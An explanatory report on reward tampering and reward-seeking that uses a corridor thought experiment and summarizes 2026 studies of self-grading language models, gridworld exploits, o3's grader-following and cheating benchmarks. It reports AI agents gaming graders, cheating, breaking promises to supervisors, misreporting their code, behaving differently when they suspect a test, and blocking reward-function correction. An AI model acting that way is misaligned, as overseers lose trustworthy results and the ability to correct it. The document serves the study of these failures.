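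Training without the button selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for leaving the corridor, reaching its right-hand end and making the sensor fire, because these always occur together. Selection alone can't determine which of them the agent will pursue when they no longer do. This undermines the common counterargument that training must produce agents that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. People sometimes illustrate the limits of selection with evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced animals that pursue food and company. *Two notions of a goal* finds the analogy unhelpful, because humans are born with very few goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. On that view, a person's learning is a closer parallel to training.

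Foresight could make tampering less likely or more likely. An agent that has come to value leaving, and understands that pressing the button would train it to press again, has a reason to stay away from it. This protects the designer only if the agent comes to value leaving and understands the effect of pressing before its first few presses. But an agent that can plan could also find a twenty-step route to the reward process without having to stumble on it by chance.

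This is a practical concern for language models, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and tampering before reinforcement learning begins. If a model reasons about what the grader will score highly and then earns a high reward, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the rest of the response. By the habit argument, the actor should then pursue reward, rather than ignore it, to the extent that reasoning about reward contributed to its successful responses.

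Whether the actor will seek the score also depends on the algorithm. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest cases are planners that predict the reward of each option and take the option with the highest. These planners compare predicted rewards when choosing, whereas a PPO actor only carries the effects of past rewards in its parameters.

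*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the score that drives learning from the states an agent acts to bring about. Once training stops, the agent still pursues those states, but the score no longer affects it. In an agent that keeps learning, as people do, the score still drives learning while the agent pursues those states, so an accidental press after deployment can change what the agent does next.

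### A planner that searches for high grades

Suppose an agent proposes plans, a grader grades them, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest grade. Alignment researchers call it grader optimization when the agent's main aim is a high grade. Such an agent gains from any plan the grader overrates, so it has a reason to look for the grader's errors. An agent that wants to get out of a corridor may use the same grades to compare routes, but it has a reason to avoid overrated plans because they would not get it out.

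The argument assumes that the grader makes errors and that the agent can find them. The harm depends on the kind of error. Suppose a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On average, the winning plan's true value is then half its score. Now suppose that one plan in 100,000 is worthless but the grader mistakenly gives it a score of 50, far above any ordinary score.

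| Plans considered | Average true value of the winner, ordinary errors only | Chance that a plan scoring 50 is among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | more than 99.99% |

If the grader's errors are ordinary, searching more plans keeps improving the result, even though the grade increasingly overstates how good it is. But a wide search will almost certainly pick a worthless plan if the errors are rare and extreme. A narrow search is safer only if the agent draws its plans more or less at random, because an agent that understands the grader and wants a high grade could think of the misleading plan first.

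An agent that values leaving itself, rather than a high grade for leaving, isn't obviously safer. The designer still has to train that value into the agent, and training also relies on imperfect evaluation. If a faulty sensor rewarded the agent for standing in A, the agent might come to value standing in A and pursue it just as competently. Any search for good outcomes can go wrong if its standard of "good" is slightly off, whether that standard comes from a separate grader or the agent's own values.

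Those who reject grader optimization can answer that an evaluator used only in training has to judge only the behavior that occurs there, while a plan grader has to judge every plan the agent ever considers, including those it devises after becoming more capable. That difference is real, but values instilled in training must also hold up in situations that training never covered. A grader also doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't exploit it. It may do better if it can inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

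Giving up planning would avoid the problem but might also make agents much less useful. As long as developers build planners, they need evaluators that stay accurate when a planner searches for high-scoring plans. A grader that only reads imagined plans can misjudge them, as the critic misjudged the unvisited cell D. If the evaluator is a sensor or a human judge, the agent can also act on it directly, as it does with the sensor button.

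An actor trained with DDPG can also end up choosing actions that its critic overrates, but it doesn't need a goal of its own to do so. To test whether an agent has grader optimization as a goal, an experimenter would have to change the plan grader after training. An agent that seeks high grades should then look for the new grader's errors, while a DDPG actor with fixed parameters should keep exploiting the old grader's errors.

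### How a desire for reward could form

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world and a learned value function. These agents can't look up the reward for an imagined situation, so they predict it from experience and choose the plan that their current predictions favor. The essay compares this to an agent with desires, plus a simple process that edits those desires whenever the actual reward differs from the predicted one. Such an agent is generally trying to do something, but not necessarily to maximize its reward.

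If the agent's world model includes its own reward signal, the agent can come to desire that signal. The essay calls this a weak wireheading drive if the agent wants more reward "other things equal", and a strong one if it cares about nothing else. According to the essay, a weak drive is more likely, because the editing process gives credit to whatever the agent has in mind when an unexpected reward arrives. Sometimes that may be the reward signal, but more often it will be food, friends or the task. By the same reasoning, nearly all humans have a weak drive, if wanting pleasure counts as wanting reward.

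The strength of the drive to seek the score itself depends partly on the order of learning. Someone who learns as a child that sweets are rewarding, and later that certain neural signals accompany the same reward, doesn't automatically start to want the signals. As in Kamin's blocking experiments, the reward is already predicted, so there is no prediction error from which to learn that the signals are valuable.

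Suppose the agent predicts the reward for a move by adding two weights, one that applies if the move leaves the corridor and one that applies if the sensor fires. Both start at 0 and have the same learning rate.

| The agent's experience | Weight for leaving | Weight for the sensor | Predicted reward for a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed leaving first and the sensor later | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noticed both from the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
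| Left many times and also pressed many times | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the agent has never pressed the button, and its desire to press it differs only because it noticed things in a different order. The last row has only one solution. Pressing the button without exiting earns 1, so the sensor's weight must be 1 and the exit's weight must be 0. Enough direct experience of tampering therefore removes the protection that the order of learning gave.

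Two other influences appear in the essay. If credit goes mainly to what comes just before an unexpected reward, the reward signal arrives too late to get much of it. The learning process may also favor simple functions of sensory input over abstract ideas such as "my reward signal".

Even a weak drive can be harmful. The agent in the second row predicts 0.5 for a press and 1 for leaving from C, so it prefers a single exit to a single press. But if it stands in A and plans to press forever, it expects 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, compared with 0.81 for leaving. Even a predicted reward of 0.09 per press would be enough to make pressing forever the better plan. The corridor makes the drive look stronger than it might be elsewhere, because the agent has no other goals there, while in a richer world pressing for long periods would mean giving up other goals.

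The agent may also interfere with its reward process without wanting reward. If it knows that the process can edit its desires, it has a reason to sabotage the process to protect its current desires. According to the essay, this is what would happen by default unless the agent comes to approve of the editing. In the corridor, an agent that wanted to keep leaving might disable the button or stop the learning program. Both count as tampering, but neither would earn the agent extra reward.

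### Whether a critic's scores are preferences

Another proposal is that human preferences are the scores given by a critic in the brain. On this view, people value privacy because their critic has learned to predict reward from situations that involve privacy. If artificial agents worked the same way, engineers could read and edit their preferences in one component.

The best-known objection is that heroin would strongly activate almost anyone's reward system, yet most people who know this don't want to take it. Their preferences therefore can't simply be whatever their reward system would respond to.

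The brain's response to heroin corresponds to the reward signal, not to the critic's prediction. In someone who has never taken the drug, the critic has had no such reward to learn from. Reading about heroin changes the person's beliefs without producing the TD error that a dose would cause. The critic can also score foreseen consequences, such as withdrawal and lost friendships, and so count them against taking the drug. So a person may refuse heroin even if the critic governs the choice. After repeated use, the critic's score for the drug would rise, and the person might well come to want it.

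The proposal also needs an explanation for why people don't satisfy themselves by daydreaming. Suppose the corridor's agent stands in A and imagines being in C, and the critic gives the imagined scene C's score of 1. A moment later the agent is still in A, with no reward, so the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 1 = −0.27. Repeated errors like this would lower the critic's score for imagining C below its score for being there, provided the critic's input differs between the two.

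The proposal fits heroin more easily than it fits actors, because a finished actor can choose without the critic that trained it. Suppose an engineer raises the critic's score for C from 1 to 50 after training. A planner that consults the critic will head for C at once and may stay there. An actor that runs without the critic will behave as before. If the actor resumes training, its next move from B to C will produce a TD error of 0.9 × 50 − 0.9 = 44.1, and its behavior will start to change. The critic's scores can therefore stand for preferences in an agent that uses them to choose, but in a finished PPO model the preferences, if there are any, must be in the actor.

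### Experiments that would separate the positions

Some of these predictions conflict, so an experiment could test them. The designer trains an agent in the corridor without the button, then installs the button and shows the agent what it does, for instance with a recording of someone else pressing it. The designer also disconnects the exit sensor and stops training, since further training would produce a TD error of −1 at every unrewarded exit from C and teach the agent not to leave.

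The designer runs the same test on a second agent that pressed the button often during training. For a third test, the designer uses this second agent but replaces the button with a lever in C, again showing the agent that the device makes the sensor fire.

| Prediction | Has seen the button but never pressed it | Pressed the button often in training | Button replaced by a lever |
|---|---|---|---|
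| The agent infers that reward itself is the goal | Tries the button and keeps pressing | Presses | Pulls the lever |
| Reward has only formed habits | Leaves | Presses | Returns to where the button was |
| The agent has a weak wireheading drive | Presses if it gives up little else | Presses more readily | Pulls the lever if it gives up little else |

A habit and a goal both lead to pressing, so the middle test can't separate the first two predictions. The lever test separates them because pulling the lever requires new moves for the same reward. The first test also requires an agent that can foresee the result. A simple actor with a stored preference for each move would leave, but only because it can't use the recording.

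The range of possible rewards could also affect the result. If a grader gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, a model that solves every task honestly already has the maximum, so tampering can't increase its reward. A commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* asks whether models would learn to maximize reward if it were a graded number instead. An experimenter could train two models on the same tasks, one with a pass-or-fail reward and one with a score that has no upper limit. If only the second model tampered on tasks it could already solve, the pass-or-fail results would have underestimated the risk.

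Experimenters also have to separate knowledge from motive. A model may predict exactly what a grader will accept and still do the task properly, so *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures this knowledge separately from exploitation. In the corridor, an agent might press the button because it wants reward, or because it expects the designer to retrain agents that earn too little. Telling it truthfully that no more training will follow removes the second reason, so an agent that keeps pressing is more likely to want the reward itself.

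## Testing a trained actor for tampering and reward-seeking

An actor that keeps pressing the corridor's sensor button may be pursuing reward or repeating a habit, or it may not have learned the way out. Counting presses doesn't show which explanation is right. An experimenter also has to know how much the reward signal favours pressing, and then see what the actor does when the reward, or its belief about the reward, changes.

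### When tampering always pays

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that tampering is the best choice in every state if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and three assumptions hold:

- The agent has a tampering action that always gives a reward of 1.
- No task action gives an average reward above some number r, which is below 1.
- The tampering action is available in every state.

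An agent that always tampers gets 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ), the highest return possible. A task action brings at most r immediately. Even if the agent tampers on every step after that, the later rewards add at most γ / (1 − γ). Tampering is therefore better by at least

1 / (1 − γ) − γ / (1 − γ) − r = 1 − r

which is positive whatever the discount factor.

Suppose the corridor had a sensor button in each cell. Pressing it forever would be worth 10 from any cell. Going right from A or B earns 0 and then at most 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 1 less than pressing forever. Leaving from C earns 1, which breaks the second assumption, but this falls even further short of 10 because the episode ends and the agent can't press again.

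Africa and Ting expect tampering when an agent can influence how its reward is measured, keeps that influence from round to round, and continues to earn more reward from it than from honest work. They tested this with two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three versions of the same training.

| Version | Does the model grade its own answer? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
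| Honest | Yes, from 0 to 1 | An outside score |
| Self-grade | Yes, from 0 to 1 | The model's own grade |

The last two versions used the same prompt, so any difference between them came from the model's control of its reward. Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples of one of three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, or summarizing a news article in one sentence. The algorithm was REINFORCE, with a running average of past rewards as its baseline instead of a learned critic, so any tampering had to work through the reward itself.

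When Llama's grade for its own summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside score as the reward, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The models' grades for their own summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grades counted as the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The models were therefore overconfident about summaries even when their grades didn't set the reward, and control of the reward added roughly 0.37. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades that counted as the reward exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20.

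A habit is enough to explain this, because the models tended to give their summaries high grades even without an incentive, so training had many high grades to reinforce. In the same way, training would reinforce pressing the button if the corridor's actor often pressed it by accident. To test whether a model had learned to seek reward, an experimenter would have to change which grade earns it, as when a lever replaced the button in the corridor.

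Mistral-7B still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat tampering and honest work as two sources of reward it can add together. But in this version the answer had no effect on the reward, so the model may just have kept the accuracy it had before training.

### When giving up the task doesn't pay

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) limited how much an agent could ever gain by tampering, so that it would lose reward by abandoning the task. Metoyer pre-registered the study, writing down predictions and statistical tests before each round of training.

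In the main task, DoorKey, a PPO agent in a small grid world has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earns 1 − 0.9t/640. The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step and falls when the agent does the matching thing. The agent gets an extra reward for reducing its overall drive:

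drive = explore² + grasp² + open²

extra reward = drive before the step − drive after it

Picking up the key early in an episode removes the grasp need and gives a reward of about 0.25, so the extra reward also guides the agent towards the goal. In some runs, Metoyer let the agent reset all three needs to 0 with an action that otherwise does nothing. Using this action counts as tampering with the reward function's input.

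#### Why the extra reward has a cap

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Write D₀ for this starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drives after each step. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted extra reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃)
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

Longer episodes also limit the extra reward to 0.75, whatever the agent does. A drive is never negative, so the terms after D₀ can't raise the total. The agent can't exceed this limit by using the reset, which only sets the next drive to 0.

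Resetting at the start of an episode yields the full reward of 0.75 at once and leaves nothing more to gain. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after sixteen steps each need is 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent loses 0.03 of reward over those steps, and a second reset only recovers that loss.

An episode that doesn't reach the goal earns no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. To see how much return agents could get by reaching the goal, Metoyer computed solutions for 200 layouts of each task after the experiments. DoorKey's shortest solutions typically take 17 steps and earn a task reward of 0.98. Where agents could reset their needs, the best solution found for each layout used the reset once or twice, still reached the goal, and had a return of at least 1.46.

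#### A failure of learning

PPO learned DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset available, and in 71 of 80 runs with the same random seeds but no reset. It learned a second task, KeyCorridor, in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents didn't behave as if they preferred tampering. After two million steps of training, their choices were still almost random. Median entropy in the four DoorKey settings was between 1.84 and 1.94, close to the maximum of ln 7 = 1.95 for a choice among seven actions. An agent acting at random would use the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents used it on only 6% to 10% of steps where needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% where needs grew faster.

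Metoyer also replayed the trained agents and found that their average return was about 0.7, less than half of what was available. A reward-seeking agent would have reset its needs once or twice and then gone to the goal. These agents had usually first reached the goal by chance early in training, after a median of about 27,000 steps, but most never learned to return to it. Of the 77 runs that reached the goal and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before losing it.

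The earlier definition of an incentive, which requires that tampering raise the agent's reward, would not have predicted this outcome. The agents had a small incentive to use the reset, but none to give up the task. So before drawing conclusions about the goals of a trained actor that tampers, it helps to compare its return with that of a known solution. If the solution earns much more, the actor has probably not learned to do the task.

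It is still unclear why the reset did so much damage. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent resets its needs so often that it collects almost the whole 0.75 without learning anything. PPO rescaled the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, and the frequent relief may then have drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. No experiment has tested this explanation.

Part of the damage follows from the reward formula. Once the needs are near 0, picking up the key or opening the door can barely reduce them, so the extra reward no longer guides the agent towards the goal. Losing that guidance would only return the agent to its performance with no extra reward, but it did worse. In DoorKey with rescaled advantages, agents with the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents that could reset slowly growing needs succeeded in 1 of 20. With the same extra reward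 and no reset, all 20 runs succeeded.

#### Putting a price on tampering

Metoyer then penalized the agent for each use of the reset. The figures for resets and episode length come from the last tenth of training.

| Price per reset | Runs that learned DoorKey | Steps that used the reset | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
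| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 22 |

A small penalty can be enough to deter an agent from using the reset, because the reset adds little to a good solution. In a simplified version of the task, it raised the best possible return by only 0.012, since the key and the door would have relieved most of the same needs anyway. The best policy there stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114. PPO's behaviour changed between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1, which is consistent with that threshold but doesn't locate it precisely. Training was also slower with a penalty of 0.1 than with no reset.

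Metoyer expected a penalty of 0.1 to fail, with 17 of 20 runs still tampering and 3 learning the task, but only 7 kept tampering and all 20 learned it. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed. One was that at least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and then failed would have partly learned the task first. That result would have suggested more strongly that tampering had displaced a task the agents knew how to do.

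Several other failures concerned a form of gaming in which the agent repeatedly picks up and drops the key to relieve its grasp need. In DoorKey without the reset, this became common as needs grew faster, reaching 18 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/30. Metoyer's formula for how tempting the gaming should be did not predict how often it happened. Metoyer also expected it in 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate. It appeared there early in training, but the agents abandoned it and learned the task.

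These results come from two small tasks and one algorithm with nearly fixed settings. The most important untested setting is PPO's bonus for random behaviour, because the failed policies were almost as random as possible. With a smaller bonus, some of them might have learned the task, or they might have settled on the reset.

### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Metoyer notes that Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained in environments they could game can later tamper with their own reward. Most later examples were found in commercial models after training, and outsiders can't rerun that training to find the cause. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) built a test that needs fewer resources by turning the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments from 2017, into text that a language model can read.

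In some of these environments, the agent receives an observed reward while a hidden reward measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao tested four models without training them in the gridworlds, and the table gives average scores for two of them.

| Environment and exploit | GPT-5-mini, observed | GPT-5-mini, hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
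| Tomato Watering: make dry tomatoes look watered | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Absent Supervisor: take a shortcut that costs reward only under supervision | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Boat Race: step back and forth over one arrow instead of finishing laps | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |

Only Tomato Watering involves tampering, since the agent can falsify the observations that determine its reward. The other two exploits are gaming. In Absent Supervisor, all four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model tracking its reward would have avoided the shortcut under supervision, so this gap between observed and hidden reward isn't evidence of reward-seeking.

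The prompts gave the models the grid and the available actions but no goal, partly to keep them from recognizing the environments. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because nothing in the prompts showed that stepping back and forth over an arrow was unintended. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9.1 to 22.0. That is still well below the 48.4 that the Thinking version reached with no instructions, but the lack of a stated goal evidently explained a good part of the gap.

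A high hidden reward can be misleading too. In an environment where stepping on a certain tile may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 because it did not resist interruption. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. After stepping on the tile and being shut down, it concluded that it had collected the object.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO on the observed reward. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models settled into the loop over one arrow, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of nearly 0. The training environments didn't include Tomato Watering, so these runs show how training affects gaming, but they don't measure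 its effect on tampering.

None of Çağatan and Zhao's remedies worked. They tried a method that compares individual steps as well as whole episodes, prompts that encouraged exploration, and a longer record of past moves. A bonus for random choices had no effect when small and made the models incoherent when ten times larger. They conclude that the models find a rewarding strategy so quickly that they never discover the intended one.

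For Boat Race, the zero-shot scores suggest a simpler reason. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the smaller models got from the loop. If both strategies earn about the same reward, there is almost no training signal for switching from one to the other, and more exploration would not help much.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

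A test for reward-seeking has to change what the model thinks will earn reward without changing its other reasons for acting. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable way to do this, because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a grader's and a user's preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the belief into the model by training. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. Their test has four steps:

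1. Choose two incompatible ways of doing the same thing, such as building a list in Python with an explicit loop or with a one-line "comprehension".
2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and other documents set in a world where the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. Then have it write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the tested model to predict the text of the first set, and another copy to predict the text of the second.
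4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader scores highly and what the users like, but they contain no examples of a model acting on this information, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Neither copy receives any reward for following the grader. In the corridor, this would be like convincing one copy of the actor that the sensor gives reward for pressing and another that it gives reward for leaving, without letting either copy try the action.

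The result is the difference between the two rates:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − rate when users want them and the grader doesn't

A model that only repeats habits should have a gap near 0, because both copies learned the same habits. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative one.

Højmark and colleagues checked whether the test could identify the party that a model had been trained to please. An earlier version, in which each set of documents gave only one party's preference, failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership must want to follow the law, and switched to comprehensions. A model that cares about users could likewise infer their wishes from the grader's. Giving the two parties directly conflicting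 preferences prevents this inference. With that change, the test correctly identified the target of all three models trained this way on short Python tasks.

#### Results for o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training. The gaps between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more obedient to whatever the documents described.

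In a second experiment, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
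|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p / (1 − p)). Højmark and colleagues average gaps in log-odds because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so a strong effect would look small in percentage points.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning the opposite nearly eliminated the behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made the model more honest, whichever way the text described the grader. Comparing the two copies of the model removes this shared effect, which a before-and-after comparison would have mixed up with the effect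 of the belief.

The gap also grew in models known to cheat. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had separately trained gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to hack its rewards. The retrained model's average grader gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, consistent with Redwood's judgment that this model had learned hacking less deeply.

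#### What the gap can and can't tell apart

These results count against the view that reinforcement learning teaches a language model only fixed habits, because such a model would not act differently after reading that the grader rewarded something else. The results do fit the broader habit argument if working out what the grader rewards often helped o3 succeed during training.

The method doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks the grader's approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. In the corridor, truthfully telling the agent that training had ended was meant to separate these motives. The documents could instill a similar belief, although the model would have to connect it to the task at hand. Højmark and colleagues found that, while working on a task, their models sometimes failed to recall what they had read. Such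 a failure would make the gap too small.

Reward-seeking also differs from tampering, because writing a comprehension to please a grader leaves the grader untouched. A model that would do this has a motive to interfere with the grader, but the test gives it no chance to. Some of the o3 checkpoints looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on the tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Reading the grader can be a first step towards tampering or gaming, but a careful programmer might also read a test file.

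The results cover only the tasks and checkpoints tested. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so the released model may behave differently. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents about the grader with those about other parties in number, length and structure, but they can't rule out a difference they didn't notice.

### What the December 2026 cheating scores measure

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were much less likely to cheat. TechRadar attributed the finding to a report in the headline above Cawley's (2026) article, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The scores come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

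*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The table adds figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

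| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Scores differ widely between developers, and they are good evidence that some current agents rarely cheat in such scenarios. But the comparison is mainly between companies. To show that cheating has declined over time, Gray Swan would need to compare each company's newer and older models on the same scenarios.

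#### Other tests give higher rates

By July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked. The two results don't conflict, since the models and tasks were different, and a model counts as cheating even if it cheats in only one run in a hundred.

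How often an agent cheats can depend as much on its setting as on its model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 pre-registered experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammates' work to see. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. An agent that does well when tested alone may do much worse in a team.

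Seeing the cheat also had a lasting effect. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. An accepted cheat shows an agent both how to cheat and that the grader accepts it. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, so imitation probably accounts for much of the effect, though acceptance increased it.

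#### Low scores and reward-seeking

These cheating rates don't measure reward-seeking. A model can cheat without thinking about reward, for example by always skipping difficult tests out of habit, as the blog post accompanying the OpenAI and Apollo study explains (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). A reward-seeker can also behave honestly if it believes that the grader rewards honesty. The late o3 checkpoint would have looked fairly trustworthy to anyone who tested only the copy that broke 9% of its promises.

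A small experiment suggests that this matters for a current model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

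The drop could reflect reward-seeking, but the model could also be taking the sentence as a hint about what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another party because of this same ambiguity. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, if Fable 5.2 often suspects a test without being told, its low benchmark scores may understate how often it cheats elsewhere. On a broader set of environments, peralice found cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, although Gray Swan gave both models the same score. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was easy to miss because the model misreported which numbers its code used.

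Gray Swan's scenarios could test for reward-seeking if an experimenter first trained two copies of a model on different documents. The first copy's documents would describe graders who penalize shortcuts and a developer who doesn't mind them. The second copy's would describe graders who reward any result that passes and a developer who forbids shortcuts. If both copies cheated equally rarely, the low rate of cheating would not depend on what the model thinks graders reward. If only the second copy cheated, the model's good behaviour would depend on its belief that graders penalize shortcuts.

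## Reducing the incentive to tamper

The penalty that stopped Metoyer's agents from resetting their needs worked because the program could count every reset. A designer who can't recognize every form of tampering needs another way to reduce the incentive. Researchers have proposed several, including changes to how an agent scores its plans and which parameters an update may alter.

### Scoring plans with the present reward function

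Everitt and colleagues analyse what they call current-reward-function optimization as a remedy for agents that could rewrite their own reward program. The agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function. A rewritten function might give enormous rewards later, but those rewards don't affect the agent's present choice.

Suppose pressing a button in A edits the corridor's program to give a reward of 100 for every move, the same change that gave endless wandering a value of 1,000. An agent that scores plans with the present program predicts that if it pressed the button, it would wander forever and never reach the exit. The present program scores that future at 0, compared with 0.81 for walking out.

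The remedy doesn't cover the earlier button, which makes the exit sensor fire. The current program reads the sensor, so it would still score a future full of false readings as 10. Pressing that button would score 0 only if the program used the agent's predicted position instead of the predicted readings.

All of this requires a world model, because the agent has to predict states before the program can score them. A PPO or GRPO actor makes no such predictions. Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that several of their remedies need an explicit model of the environment, while engineers often prefer agents without one because such agents avoid the computation that planning requires.

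#### Why the agent may resist correction

Suppose the designer is about to replace the program with one that rewards staying in A, and the change will take effect after the agent's next move. The agent can block the change by flipping a switch in A, which takes one move. If it walks towards the exit instead, the new program will make it turn back, and that future is worth 0 under the current program. Flipping the switch and then leaving is worth 0.729. An agent that foresees how its behaviour would change therefore blocks the correction.

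Everitt and colleagues describe a second design, which plans as if the present reward function will govern all its later actions. That agent expects 0.81 from walking out and 0.729 from flipping the switch first, so it leaves the switch alone. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks. An optimal agent of the first design avoids the user and collects rocks, while an optimal agent of the second design lets the user correct the function and collects diamonds. Which design is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about the agent blocking corrections.

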